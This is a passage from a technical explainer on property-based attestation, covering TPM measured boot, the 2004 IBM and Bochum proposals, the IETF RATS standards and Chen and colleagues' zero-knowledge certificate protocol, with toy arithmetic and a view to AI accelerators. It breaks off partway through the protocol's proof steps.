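# Property-based attestation: the protocols from trusted computing and their use for AI accelerators

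## What is property-based attestation, and what was wrong with reporting exact measurements?

Property-based attestation is a way for a computer to prove to a remote party that it behaves as required, without revealing exactly which software and firmware it runs. Suppose two machines run different operating systems, and both keep programs isolated from one another. A company about to send confidential data to either machine needs to know that the isolation holds, but not which operating system provides it. Property-based attestation lets both machines give the company the same answer. In the older method, each machine sends an exact fingerprint of everything it loaded at start-up, and the company has to work out from that whether programs are isolated.

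Two research groups set out the idea in 2004: Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory, in *Property Attestation*, and Sadeghi and Stüble at the Ruhr University in Bochum, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. Both had in mind PCs with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores measurements of a computer's software and signs reports of them. The same problem arises with AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar processors that train and run AI models, because their attestation also reports exact measurements. An operator may need to prove something about such a machine to a customer, a rival or a foreign government, but want to keep the firmware and software private.

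### How a computer reports what it runs

Attestation on a PC begins when the power comes on. The first code to run is a small piece of firmware that everyone has to trust, because nothing runs before it to check it. This firmware computes a cryptographic hash of the next piece of code, a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the code changes. The hash is called a measurement. The firmware passes it to the TPM, and only then starts the code it has measured. That code measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure applications. This sequence is called measured boot.

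The TPM keeps the measurements in special registers, and software cannot write a value of its own choosing into them. It can only extend them, by this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine measures a boot loader and then an operating system kernel. The register first becomes H(0 ‖ loader) and then H(H(0 ‖ loader) ‖ kernel), so the final number depends on both measurements and their order. A malicious kernel can extend the register further once it is running, but it cannot remove the measurement the boot loader already made of it, because that would require running the hash function backwards.

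One register may combine thousands of measurements, and its final value does not show what they were. The host (everything on the platform outside the security chip) therefore keeps a log of the files it measured. The log needs no protection of its own, because anyone can replay its entries through the formula, and an altered log will give a value that differs from the register's.

Attestation begins when the remote party (the verifier) sends the platform a fresh random number. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, using an attestation key whose private half never leaves the chip. The signed message is called a quote. The random number stops a machine from reusing a quote it recorded before it was infected. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),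 2024) describes what the verifier does next with a router or a switch. It checks the signature and the random number, replays the log against the signed registers, and compares the log entries with reference values, the known good measurements that the manufacturer usually supplies. Little of this has changed since 2004 apart from the hash function. Early chips used SHA-1, for which researchers have since found ways to make two files share a hash, and current ones can use SHA-256.

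The platform's configuration is the full set of its register values, written cs = (PCR₀, …, PCRₙ), where PCR stands for Platform Configuration Register. A signed report of the exact configuration is called binary attestation because the hashes are computed from program binaries.

Measured boot records malicious code but doesn't stop it from running. The verifier detects the code because the measurements don't match the expected values. The registers also describe the platform only as it was at startup, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the running operating system leaves no trace in them. Sadeghi and Stüble thought the operating systems of the day were far too easy to subvert this way and wanted a small security kernel beneath them. Property-based attestation has the same weakness because it starts from the same registers.

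### The case against exact measurements

Most of the trouble with binary attestation comes from the number of acceptable configurations, all of which a verifier has to know in advance. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) notes that this number grows exponentially with patches, compiler options and software versions. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) attributes the growth to vendors issuing many small patches, any subset of which users may install in any order. Twenty optional patches to one program allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Each combination counts as a new configuration because the slightest change to a measured file alters the result, whether or not it matters for security (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008, *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*).

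Updates can then make attestation fail, because the verifier's list of approved software tends to lag behind the software itself. Haldar and colleagues expected some users to delay patching just to keep passing attestation. Updates also interfere with sealing, a second TPM function that encrypts data so that the chip releases it only while the registers hold a chosen value. Installing a security patch changes the registers, so the data stays locked even though the machine is probably safer than before. The same happens when a backup is restored to an equivalent but not identical machine.

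The burden on verifiers also affects competition, which was the objection that Sadeghi and Stüble listed first. No bank or film distributor can examine every operating system at every patch level, so it will approve a few mainstream ones and leave out Linux, whatever its merits. Sadeghi and Stüble also imagined deliberate exclusion. Large vendors and content providers could agree to shut out a competitor, or a vendor could seal documents to its own word processor so that OpenOffice could not open them. It is hard to judge how likely any of this was in 2004, and they granted that most complaints about trusted computing were speculative. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) still warn, in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, a draft written for the IETF, that verifiers can use the same details to enforce vendor lock-in or to exclude products that comply with every relevant standard.

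A quote and its log also show which software a machine runs, so an attacker who obtains them can look up which known vulnerabilities to try without probing the machine. Even Fedorkow and colleagues, who recommend binary attestation for network equipment, note that administrators may want to keep the records confidential for this reason. Exact measurements can also undermine anonymity. The TPM's designers provided a protocol, Direct Anonymous Attestation, that lets a chip prove it is genuine without identifying itself, but Poritz and colleagues point out that a sufficiently unusual configuration can still identify the machine.

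For Haldar and colleagues, the most serious failing was that a hash identifies a program but carries no information about what the program does. A verifier who recognises the hash still has to take the vendor's word for the program's behaviour, and a program that passes attestation may be full of bugs. This objection applies even to a single machine whose configuration never changes. Hiding the configuration does not answer it, because somebody still has to connect the hash to the behaviour.

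The other objections are much weaker in closed settings, where configurations are few and stable, such as a company network whose managed devices should all run one of a handful of approved set-ups. Poritz and colleagues at IBM concede that binary attestation is practical and efficient there, and that it need not cause problems of privacy or openness. Haldar and colleagues make the same exception for cash machines.

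In practice, attestation still largely relies on exact measurements, despite the criticism. The procedure that Fedorkow and colleagues describe covers only network equipment and explicitly excludes uses that need privacy. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, part of the documentation for its network devices, describes how the company publishes reference values for each software and firmware release. *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM, still defines attestation as establishing that a device has a "known configuration". Its contributors included engineers from NVIDIA and AMD, which both make AI accelerators. The case for property-based attestation is therefore weak where one owner both runs and checks a uniform fleet. It is much stronger where the platform and verifier belong to different organisations, the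 software varies, and the platform's owner has information to keep from the verifier.

### What counts as a property

Sadeghi and Stüble define a property only informally, as describing an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to some requirement, usually a security requirement. Their examples include strict separation of processes and built-in measures that comply with privacy law. Poritz and colleagues give a broader range of examples, including the absence of certain vulnerabilities, a formal security evaluation of a particular Linux edition, and even a high probability that a server farm will be available around the clock. The last example is a stretch, since availability depends on power supplies and staff as much as on anything a TPM measures at start-up.

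The protocols rely on the fact that many configurations can share one property. A verifier who learns only the property cannot tell which of those configurations it is dealing with. The more configurations satisfy the property, the better it hides the actual one, and if only one does, it hides nothing.

Sadeghi and Stüble then imagine an ideal component that could work out a platform's properties by itself, and set eight requirements for it:

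1. Security: the component vouches only for certified configurations.
2. Accountability: if the trusted third party that does the certifying misbehaves, others can detect it.
3. Revocability: the third party can withdraw its approval from particular chips or designs, for instance after someone breaks one.
4. Non-discrimination: verifiers cannot favour particular configurations, and learn nothing about the one in use.
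5. Unlinkability: a verifier cannot tell that two attestations came from the same platform.
6. Availability: sealed data stays readable after a change that leaves the properties intact.
7. Privacy: users control which property their platform attests.
8. Low complexity: any additions to the security hardware stay cheap.

These requirements conflict with one another. Putting the whole check inside the TPM, for example, would help with security and non-discrimination but make the chip more complex and expensive. Later work concentrated on two of the eight and defined them precisely. In their 2008 paper, Chen and colleagues call these two evidence authentication and configuration privacy. Evidence authentication guarantees that a platform without an acceptable configuration cannot pass. Configuration privacy guarantees that the verifier cannot tell which acceptable configuration the platform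 has. It holds only if the host is honest, because no protocol can stop a host from announcing what it runs.

### Control, analysis and delegation

Nobody has built the ideal component, and Sadeghi and Stüble doubted that anyone could soon. They thought working out a platform's properties from its configuration was difficult if not impossible in practice. The 2006 paper by Chen and colleagues, including Sadeghi and Stüble, distinguishes three ways around this problem: controlling the code, analysing it, or delegating the judgement to someone else.

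In code control, a trusted component restricts what the rest of the machine can do. SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that enforces access rules, can be this component. The platform then attests to SELinux and its policy, and it can run any application that the policy covers.

Code analysis derives the property from the program itself. In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it behaves safely, which the receiving machine can check. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype around a trusted virtual machine, a software layer that runs portable code such as Java bytecode and inspects it for the verifier. It can confirm, for example, that a program uses only a restricted interface for input and output, and the verifier can also send its own analysis code for the virtual machine to run. Their method does not extend to native machine code, which they judged to have too little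 structure for this kind of analysis. The virtual machine and everything beneath it still need ordinary attestation by hash, so the approach reduces but does not eliminate the part of the platform that the verifier must recognise exactly.

Delegation relies on a third party that both sides trust to decide whether a configuration has a given property. That party might sign property certificates, each stating that a particular configuration has a particular property, or it might act as a verification proxy, which inspects the exact measurements and passes on only the conclusion. Soon after the Bochum paper appeared, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold wrote in a blog post, *Property-based Remote Attestation*, that the paper's designs looked easier to implement than semantic attestation and useful for a wider range of applications. Delegation also gives cryptographers a well-defined problem, which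 is how the platform can prove that the configuration the TPM signed is the one the third party certified, without revealing it. However, the proof can be no more reliable than the third party's judgement.

### The cryptographic tools

In a commitment, the sender fixes a secret number and gives the recipient a value that hides it. The sender can later reveal the number but cannot change it. In attestation, the TPM can sign a commitment to the configuration instead of the configuration itself. The verifier then knows that a genuine chip has fixed some configuration, but not which one.

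A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Typically the prover commits to a random value, the verifier sends back an unpredictable challenge, and the prover answers with a combination of the random value, the challenge and the secret. Someone without the secret will almost certainly fail, and the random value hides the secret in the answer. Ounsworth and Tschofenig give the examples of proving that a firmware version is recent enough without revealing the version, and proving that a component is on an approved list without revealing which entry it is. Sadeghi and Stüble could rely on a general theorem that such proofs exist for any statement whose proof a computer can check quickly, since the signatures on a quote and a certificate can be checked quickly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the zero-knowledge proof will be fast enough to use, so the protocols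 in later papers needed special-purpose proofs.

A ring signature lets anyone verify that a message was signed with a private key matching one of a list of public keys, without learning which one. The signer can put the list together alone, whereas the related group signatures need a manager to issue the keys. For attestation, Chen and colleagues in 2008 derived one public key from each configuration on an agreed list, so that the platform has a matching private key only if its own committed configuration is on the list. A valid signature then proves that the platform runs one of the listed configurations.

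## How can a third party vouch for a platform's properties?

Delegation splits the work into two steps. First, someone with the time and skill examines a configuration, decides which properties it has and signs that judgement. They can do this months in advance and don't need to know about any particular platform. Later, when a verifier asks about a platform, some component matches the platform's measurements against the signed judgements, and this component sees the exact configuration. The designs from 2004 differ mainly in whether the matching is done by a separate server, software on the platform, or the security chip.

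The signed judgement is a property certificate. In Sadeghi and Stüble's version, the certificate issuer signs a configuration and a property together:

certificate = Sign(issuer's private key; cs, P)

Here P is the property, for example "keeps programs isolated from one another". The certificate mentions no particular machine, so one certificate works for every platform that runs cs. But it contains cs, so a platform that gave the certificate to the verifier would reveal cs, which it wanted to hide. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) also points out that the certificate proves only that the issuer signed it, not that anybody inspected the software.

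Poritz and colleagues at IBM let certificates cover single components as well as whole configurations, and divide the signing between two kinds of organisation. Component directories, such as a software vendor's database, identify the product each hash belongs to. Property certifiers state which security properties the product has. A certifier might be the manufacturer, a laboratory that evaluates products against a security standard, or a company that approves the software on its own machines. A verifier can then trust a distributor to match files to products without trusting its judgement of their security.

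Certifying components separately also means fewer certificates. The twenty optional patches that produce a million configurations need only about twenty certificates. But somebody still has to work out the platform's properties from those of its components, and the IBM paper gives no general rule for this.

### The IBM protocol, message by message

Poritz and colleagues place a verification proxy between the two sides. To the platform, the proxy behaves like an ordinary verifier that wants exact measurements. To the verifier, it behaves like a platform that can prove properties. Both sides know the proxy's public key in advance. The verifier also has a trust policy, which lists the directories and certifiers it believes. The protocol then runs as follows:

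1. The verifier sends the proxy a random 160-bit number, its trust policy, and the name of the attestation key of the platform it is asking about.
2. The proxy forwards the random number and the key's name to the platform over an authenticated channel. The platform checks that the request comes from a proxy it trusts, and it may refuse.
3. The platform asks its TPM for a quote that includes the random number.
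4. The platform sends the quote and the measurement log to the proxy over a confidential channel.
5. The proxy checks the quote, replays the log and identifies each component, using only directories that the trust policy allows. It then looks up property certificates from the allowed certifiers and derives the platform's properties.
6. The proxy signs a message containing the verifier's original request and the list of properties, and sends it to the verifier.

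The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the message contains its own request, including the random number. The proxy may use a different random number with the platform, since only the proxy needs to check that the quote is fresh. The proxy should also report no properties unless the platform measures everything up to its applications, because an unmeasured program could undermine all of those properties.

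Both the verifier and the platform's owner must trust the proxy to report correctly. The owner must also trust it to keep the measurements secret.

The verifier never sees a hash, but it names the platform's attestation key at the start, so it can recognise the same platform next time. It also receives every property that the platform can establish under the trust policy, including any it doesn't need, and each extra property rules out some configurations. Poritz and colleagues mention an alternative in which the verifier sends its requirements and receives only a yes or a no. This reveals less about the platform but more about the verifier, and businesses are often reluctant to disclose their requirements. When they wrote, how the two sides should negotiate what each discloses was an open problem.

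### How a trust policy can reveal the vendor

Suppose three configurations, A, B and C, are in use and all isolate programs. A and B are two patch levels of an operating system from a vendor called North, and C comes from its competitor, South. North certifies its own products. An independent laboratory has certified A and C but has not yet examined B, North's latest patch.

| Configuration | Certificate from North | Certificate from the laboratory |
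|---|---|---|
| A: North's system | Yes | Yes |
| B: North's system with the latest patch | Yes | No |
| C: South's system | No | Yes |

The verifier trusts only North. If the platform runs A or B, the proxy finds a certificate from North and reports that the platform isolates programs. If the platform runs C, the proxy may hold the laboratory's certificate but cannot use it, so it reports nothing, even though C isolates programs just as well. The verifier can therefore infer from the result whether the platform runs North's or South's operating system, although it asked only about isolation. It can then turn away South's customers, which is the kind of discrimination that property-based attestation was supposed to prevent.

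Poritz and colleagues noticed that trust in a single vendor has this effect. They suggest that a platform's own policy could make it refuse to attest when the trust policy is too narrow. This hides the vendor only if platforms with North's software also refuse, and their owners have little reason to do that because their platforms would pass.

If the verifier trusts only the laboratory, a platform that passes could be running A or C, so its vendor stays hidden. But a platform running B fails, because its owner promptly installed a patch and the laboratory has not certified the result. A verifier that asks twice, once under each policy, can identify the configuration exactly, because A passes both times, B passes only with North, and C passes only with the laboratory. A single request that accepts either certifier gives the most privacy, since all three configurations pass and the verifier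 learns only that the platform has the property.

### Where the proxy runs

The verifier relies on the proxy's software, so the proxy has to prove what it runs. Poritz and colleagues use binary attestation for this, because property-based attestation would require a second proxy to vouch for the first, a third to vouch for the second, and so on. The proxy's own TPM signs the proxy's exact configuration, and the verifier and the platform each compare it with a short list of approved ones. The usual objections to exact measurements mostly don't apply here, because a proxy does one fixed job, a few standard configurations are enough, and nobody needs to hide them.

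The proxy can run on a dedicated server that stores recent copies of the certificates, and the platform's owner may operate it. In the IBM paper's example, a company's firewall acts as the proxy for employees' computers, so the details of their configurations never leave the company. The company has an interest in a favourable answer, so an outside verifier has no reason to take its word. The firewall therefore uses binary attestation to show the verifier that it runs the approved proxy software.

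The proxy can also run on the platform itself. A microkernel, a very small operating system core, can divide one machine into isolated compartments and give each a virtual TPM (a TPM emulated in software). One compartment runs the proxy and another runs the owner's operating system. The proxy appraises the measurements of the owner's compartment, and the verifier receives exact measurements of the proxy's compartment only. The owner's configuration stays on the machine, and no other server has to be online. But a virtual TPM is only as reliable as the software that provides it, so the verifier has to recognise and trust the microkernel as well.

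This second arrangement also leaves the proxy in the physical possession of the party that would gain most from a false answer. Imamura considers the same problem for auditing programs that run inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted attestation keys from current TEEs by tapping the memory bus with equipment that cost under a thousand dollars. Anyone with such a key can forge reports. Imamura therefore recommends a host with no incentive to cheat either side, such as a cloud provider. Hosting a verification proxy this way gives up some secrecy, because the measurements have to leave the platform.

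### Checking certificates on the platform

Sadeghi and Stüble worried about the performance of an online go-between, and most of their designs do without one. In the most direct design, the TPM itself checks the property certificate. It receives the property P that the verifier wants, the public key of an issuer the verifier accepts, a certificate stating that some configuration cs′ has some property P′, and the verifier's random number r. It checks that the issuer's signature is valid, that P′ = P, and that cs′ matches its own registers. If so, it signs P and r. The verifier sees only the property, and neither side needs to trust a new component, because both already rely on the TPM.

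In the scheme as described, the chip signs the property and the random number but not the issuer's key. Unless the request reaches the chip over a protected channel, a dishonest host could invent an issuer, write its own certificate and get a genuine signature from the chip. Having the chip sign the issuer's key as well could prevent this. The cost of the new TPMs that the scheme needs is a bigger obstacle. Sadeghi and Stüble thought the extra complexity acceptable compared with that of Direct Anonymous Attestation, which the TPM specification had just adopted.

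Their trusted attestation service makes the same check in software and works with an unmodified TPM. At set-up, the service uses ordinary binary attestation to prove the platform's exact configuration to the issuer, and creates a signing key. The issuer certifies this key and seals the certificate to that TPM and configuration. After that, a verifier sends the service a property, a list of acceptable issuers and a random number. If the service has a suitable property certificate for the current configuration, it signs the random number and returns the signature with the issuer's certificate for its key.

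This is close to IBM's proxy in a compartment, but IBM's verifier has to recognise the proxy's exact configuration. Here the issuer has already checked the service, so the verifier needs only the issuer's public key. This is more convenient, but the verifier depends on a judgement that the issuer may have made long ago.

Both sides have to trust the service and the operating system beneath it. An attacker who takes over the operating system also controls the service, so Sadeghi and Stüble saw no point in running it on Windows or Linux to vouch for anything more secure than those systems. They favoured a small security kernel, which would also keep other programs out of the service's memory. They warned that an attacker could eavesdrop on the memory bus, as the TEE.fail attack later did. Before an update, the service must seal its keys to the new configuration to keep them, and it should do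 so only if a certificate shows that the new configuration has the same property.

Group signatures remove the need to look up a certificate at each attestation. In a group signature scheme, many private keys correspond to one public key, and a verifier cannot tell which private key produced a signature. The issuer creates one public key for each property and gives each acceptable configuration its own private key. When a platform requests the key for its configuration cs, the issuer seals the key to cs. To attest, the platform signs the verifier's random number. A valid signature shows that the platform could open one of the sealed keys and therefore runs a configuration the issuer approved.

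The issuer can add newly approved configurations to the group, and some schemes also let it exclude old ones. Group signatures normally include a party who can trace any signature to the key that made it, and therefore to a configuration. If the issuer has this power, it can identify the configuration even though the verifier can't. If the TPM releases the key for the host to sign with, instead of signing itself, an attacker who breaks into one machine can copy the key and attest from any other.

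Kursawe and Stüble had earlier suggested that the TPM sign a configuration encrypted with a third party's public key. The third party would decrypt it only in a dispute, so, as Sadeghi and Stüble observe, the verifier cannot check the property at the time of the transaction.

In all these designs, certifiers and issuers know the configurations they examine. The second column of the table lists who learns which of those configurations the owner's platform runs. The owner has to trust that party to keep this secret.

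| Design | Who learns the platform's configuration | Who else must be online at each attestation | What the verifier trusts besides the chip and the certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy on a separate machine | The proxy | The proxy | The proxy's software |
| Proxy in a compartment | Nobody outside the platform | Nobody | The proxy's software and the microkernel |
| TPM checks the certificate | Nobody outside the platform | Nobody | Nothing more |
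| Trusted attestation service | The issuer, at set-up | Nobody | The service and the security kernel |
| Group signatures | The issuer, when it supplies the key | Nobody | Nothing more if the TPM signs, otherwise the host |

Going by the table, a TPM that checks certificates is the best of the five, but manufacturers would have to be persuaded to build such a chip. A zero-knowledge proof that the platform holds a suitable certificate can offer similar privacy without changing the chip's role, and the later protocols use such proofs.

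### The proxy in the internet's attestation standard

The proxy design is the one that reached the IETF, the internet's standards body, even though the proxy sees everything. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the IETF's general model of attestation. The platform is called the "Attester", and its signed measurements are called "Evidence". The proxy, called the "Verifier", appraises the Evidence and signs "Attestation Results". The remote party that wanted the assurance, called the "relying party", acts on those results. In IETF documents, then, "verifier" means the proxy, not the party that depends on its answer. Reference value providers and endorsers also supply the proxy with information, and the endorsers vouch for the hardware's ability to measure and sign.

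This model has no exact equivalent of the property certifier. In IBM's protocol, the verifier sent a list of the certifiers it trusted with every request. In RATS, the proxy's owner sets the policy for appraising Evidence, and the relying party decides only whether to accept the proxy's conclusions. Birkholz and colleagues see an advantage in the relying party having to trust one organisation instead of many. This arrangement also makes the leak in the North and South example harder to exploit, because the relying party no longer picks the certifiers. The relying party could still insist on a proxy that approves only North's products.

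The disadvantage is that the relying party may not know who made the judgement behind a result. The charter of the IETF's RATS working group, included in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, describes the proxy as a trusted third party with links to the supply chain and leaves the format of appraisal policies out of scope.

Evidence can reach the proxy by two routes, which differ greatly in privacy. In the passport model, the platform sends Evidence to the proxy, receives a signed result and shows it to relying parties. The relying party never handles the Evidence, and the proxy can be offline when the platform presents the result. In the background-check model, the platform sends Evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the proxy. The relying party is supposed to treat the Evidence as opaque, but nothing in the model prevents it from reading it. The draft standard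 *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) lists this leak among the model's drawbacks. IBM's protocol avoided it by sending the measurements straight to the proxy.

A passport can go out of date, and a different machine might try to use it. Voit and colleagues address both risks by having the relying party send its own random number, which the platform's security hardware signs together with a hash of the result. The result identifies the hardware that the proxy examined, so the relying party can check that the same hardware made the signature. The relying party can also estimate the result's age and reject it if it is too old.

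The standard also follows IBM's design on how to secure the proxy and where to place it. A relying party can require the proxy to attest itself before accepting its results, and a platform can require the same before handing over Evidence. If both sides must attest, one has to go first, with Evidence that is safe to reveal to a party it hasn't verified. In IBM's design, the proxy goes first. A device can also contain its own proxy. For example, in a large router built from separate modules, the main module can appraise the others and pass on only the results.

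### What a standard result reveals

RATS leaves the format of results to other documents, which therefore determine how much a relying party learns. The draft by Voit and colleagues defines eight kinds of claim that a proxy can make, and several resemble the properties in the 2004 papers. The "runtime-opaque" claim, for example, has the value 2 if the platform's programs run encrypted in a TEE that hides them from the operating system, and 96 if their memory is unacceptably exposed. The "configuration" claim has the value 3 if the proxy finds no known vulnerabilities and 32 if it finds some. Every value falls into one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated or none. A relying party can therefore apply the same rule to machines from any manufacturer.

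*Remote Posture Assessment for Systems, Containers, and Applications at Scale* (Moriarty, Wiseman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader result that covers a complete set of benchmarks or controls defined by an outside body. The platform would not have to send evidence for each item, and the relying party would learn only that the platform meets the whole set.

These claims could give good configuration privacy on their own, but Voit and colleagues also require platforms to expose certain identities. Every type of platform must reveal the chip's vendor and the specific hardware and firmware. TEEs must also reveal the "target environment", meaning the particular software build. One of the draft's examples is MRENCLAVE, an exact measurement (a hash) of the code inside an Intel SGX enclave. A relying party that receives all these identities has little left to learn about a TEE's configuration.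 Platforms with a TPM offer more privacy because the software identity is optional for them. The draft's section on privacy contained only placeholder text in May 2026.

*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed message to carry the claims. The message must include the time, the identity of the proxy's software and an overall status for each part of the device. A part's status can be no better than its worst individual claim. A relying party can ask for the status without the separate claims. This is the most private option, but the draft recommends against it because it is less informative.

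The message can also carry the platform's full raw Evidence, and every JSON example in the draft includes it. One example also lists a measurement for each software component, along with the certified product's name and firmware version. Fossati and colleagues say it should be possible to leave the raw Evidence out. Configuration privacy therefore depends on the proxy's operator, whom the platform's owner has to trust to set up the software correctly. Even without the Evidence, a message may name the policies that the proxy applied. If one of them covers only North's products, the relying party again learns the vendor.

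## How does a platform prove it holds a property certificate without showing which one?

In 2006 Chen and colleagues published a protocol that needs no verification proxy and lets the certificate issuer stay offline once it has signed its property certificates. The platform downloads the certificate for its own configuration and gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof about it.

Holding a certificate proves nothing, because the certificates are public and anyone can download them. The platform has to show that the certificate matches what its TPM measured. To do this, it must connect two signatures, the issuer's on the pair (cs, ps) and the TPM's on the platform's measurements. Here ps is a number that stands for the property, and P now stands for a large prime. To keep cs hidden, the TPM signs a commitment to it and the host disguises the certificate. The host then proves that the commitment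 and the disguised certificate contain the same cs, without revealing it.

### The certificate

The general method for zero-knowledge proofs turns the signature check into a circuit of logic gates and proves that some input satisfies the circuit. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols*, judged this method too inefficient for practical use. They designed a signature that anyone can check with one equation between powers, because much faster proofs exist for equations of that kind. Chen and colleagues use a variant of this signature scheme for their certificates.

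The issuer picks two large secret primes and multiplies them to get n, which has 2,048 bits. It also picks four random squares modulo n, called R₀, R₁, S and Z, and publishes them with n. To certify that configuration cs has property ps, it chooses a random prime e and a random number v, and computes

A = (Z / (R₀^cs · R₁^ps · S^v))^(1/e) mod n

The certificate is the triple (A, e, v). Anyone can check it by confirming that e has the right length and that

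Z = A^e · R₀^cs · R₁^ps · S^v mod n

The power 1/e means an e-th root modulo n. The issuer can compute it because it knows the two primes, and cryptographers believe that nobody else can. The security proof needs the slightly stronger "strong RSA" assumption that nobody, given n and a random number u, can find a root of u, even if they can choose any exponent above 1. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proved that any efficient method of forging these signatures, even one that uses many genuine signatures, would break this assumption.

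The configuration cs and the property ps have separate bases, R₀ and R₁, so the host can reveal ps and keep cs hidden. Most signature schemes hash everything into one number before signing. With such a scheme, the host would have to prove in zero knowledge that it had computed the hash correctly, which is much slower.

A toy example with n = 77 shows the arithmetic. Let S = 4, R₀ = 16, R₁ = 64 and Z = 60. All four are powers of 4 (4¹, 4², 4³ and 4⁷), and 4¹⁵ = 1 modulo 77, so it is enough to add exponents and drop multiples of 15. Suppose the issuer certifies configuration cs = 5 for property ps = 2 with the certificate A = 36, e = 7, v = 3. Since 36 is 4⁹, the right-hand side of the equation is

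36⁷ · 16⁵ · 64² · 4³ = 64 · 67 · 15 · 64 = 60 mod 77

which equals Z. For configuration 6 the same certificate gives 36 instead of 60, so it isn't valid.

The certificate's numbers must also meet length limits, because the equation alone is easy to satisfy. A cheat could forge a certificate for any configuration by setting e = 1 and solving for A, which requires no root. A cheat could also take a genuine certificate for cs and divide A by R₀. The result satisfies the equation for cs + e, because dividing A by R₀ removes a factor of R₀^e and adding e to cs restores it. In the toy example, this turns the certificate for configuration 5 into (60, 7, 3), which satisfies the equation for configuration 12. The scheme prevents both attacks by requiring a long e and a short cs. In the protocol, cs and ps have 160 bits each and e has 368. A platform with several registers would therefore hash their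 values into a single 160-bit cs.

### The chip's commitment

The verifier starts an attestation by sending a random number, Nv. The TPM then takes these steps:

1. It picks two random numbers of its own, Nt and r.
2. It computes the commitment C = g^cs · h^r mod P, where cs is the platform's actual configuration.
3. It signs C, Nv, Nt and the public values g, h, P and Q with its attestation key.
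4. It gives the signature, C, r and Nt to the host.

This is a Pedersen commitment. P is a 1,632-bit prime, and g and h generate a group of prime order Q, so exponents that differ by a multiple of Q give the same result. For a given C, every possible cs has exactly one matching r modulo Q. C alone therefore reveals nothing about cs, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

With P = 23, Q = 11, g = 3 and h = 2, the commitment to cs = 5 using r = 6 is 3⁵ · 2⁶ mod 23 = 4. But 3⁶ · 2⁹ mod 23 is also 4, so someone who sees only the 4 cannot tell whether the configuration is 5 or 6.

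The same fact could let a dishonest host claim that a commitment to 5 was a commitment to 6. To do so, it needs a second pair (cs*, r*) that gives the same C. From two such pairs anyone can work out the power of h that equals g:

log of g to base h = (r* − r) / (cs − cs*) mod Q

In the toy example this is 3 / (−1) = 8 mod 11, and 2⁸ = 3 mod 23. Finding such a power is the discrete logarithm problem, which is easy for a prime like 23 and infeasible for one with 1,632 bits. The host therefore cannot change the committed value unless whoever generated g and h kept the logarithm and gave it to the host. The chip signs g and h along with C so that the host cannot swap in a pair whose logarithm it knows.

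The commitment requires less computation from the chip than the RSA signature that follows, by a rough count of multiplications. But TPMs have no command that commits to the register values in this way, so the protocol needs a chip with a new function.

### Masking the certificate

If the host sent A to the verifier, the verifier could look it up in the public list of certificates and read off the configuration. The host therefore picks a random number w and replaces two parts of the certificate:

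A′ = A · S^w mod n and v′ = v − w·e

The masked certificate is still valid, because the changes cancel out in the equation:

A′^e · S^v′ = A^e · S^(w·e) · S^(v − w·e) = A^e · S^v

With w = 2, the toy certificate (36, 7, 3) becomes (37, 7, −11), since 36 · 4² = 37 mod 77 and 3 − 2·7 = −11. The check gives

37⁷ · 16⁵ · 64² · 4⁻¹¹ = 16 · 67 · 15 · 25 = 60 mod 77

as before. The host can now send A′ openly. A verifier with a complete list of certificates gains nothing from it, because for every A on the list some w turns it into the same A′. Masking leaves e unchanged, however, and each certificate has its own e, so the host has to keep e secret. It also keeps v′ and cs secret.

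*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) sets out two conditions for this disguise in the closely related protocol that lets a TPM prove it is genuine. One concerns the length of w. Chen and colleagues draw w from numbers as long as n, which makes some values of A′ slightly more likely than others. Camenisch makes w 80 bits longer, so the unevenness becomes negligible. An attacker would have to compute discrete logarithms modulo n to exploit the shorter w, so the weakness is mostly theoretical, and lengthening w takes little extra computation.

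The other condition matters more if the issuer is dishonest. Multiplying by powers of S disguises A completely only if A is a power of S. In the toy example, 4 generates all fifteen squares, so every A qualifies. If the issuer had published S = 64 instead, S would have only five different powers. The possible values of A would fall into three groups of five, and masking would never move a value from one group to another. The issuer could then tell a friendly verifier which group each configuration was in. Camenisch has the issuer prove that it formed its key correctly, which is slow but only has to happen once. The protocol by Chen and colleagues omits this proof and assumes the issuer is fully trusted.

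### The proof

The host now has to convince the verifier that it knows numbers cs, e, v′ and r for which two equations hold:

Z / R₁^ps = A′^e · R₀^cs · S^v′ mod n

C = g^cs · h^r mod P

The first equation says that A′ belongs to a valid certificate for property ps, and the second that C is a commitment. Because cs is the same number in both, the certified configuration must be the one the chip measured. The proof follows the usual pattern of random values, a challenge and responses:

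1. The host picks four random numbers, k_e, k_cs, k_v and k_r, one for each secret.
2. It computes T₁ = A′^(k_e) · R₀^(k_cs) · S^(k_v) mod n and T₂ = g^(k_cs) · h^(k_r) mod P, which have the same form as the two equations.
3. It hashes T₁ and T₂ together with C, the property, the public keys and both random numbers. The 160-bit result is the challenge, c.
4. It computes four responses: s_cs = k_cs + c·cs, s_v = k_v + c·v′, s_r = k_r + c·r and s_e = k_e + c·(e − 2^367).
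5. It sends the verifier A′, C, the chip's signature, Nt, c and the four responses.

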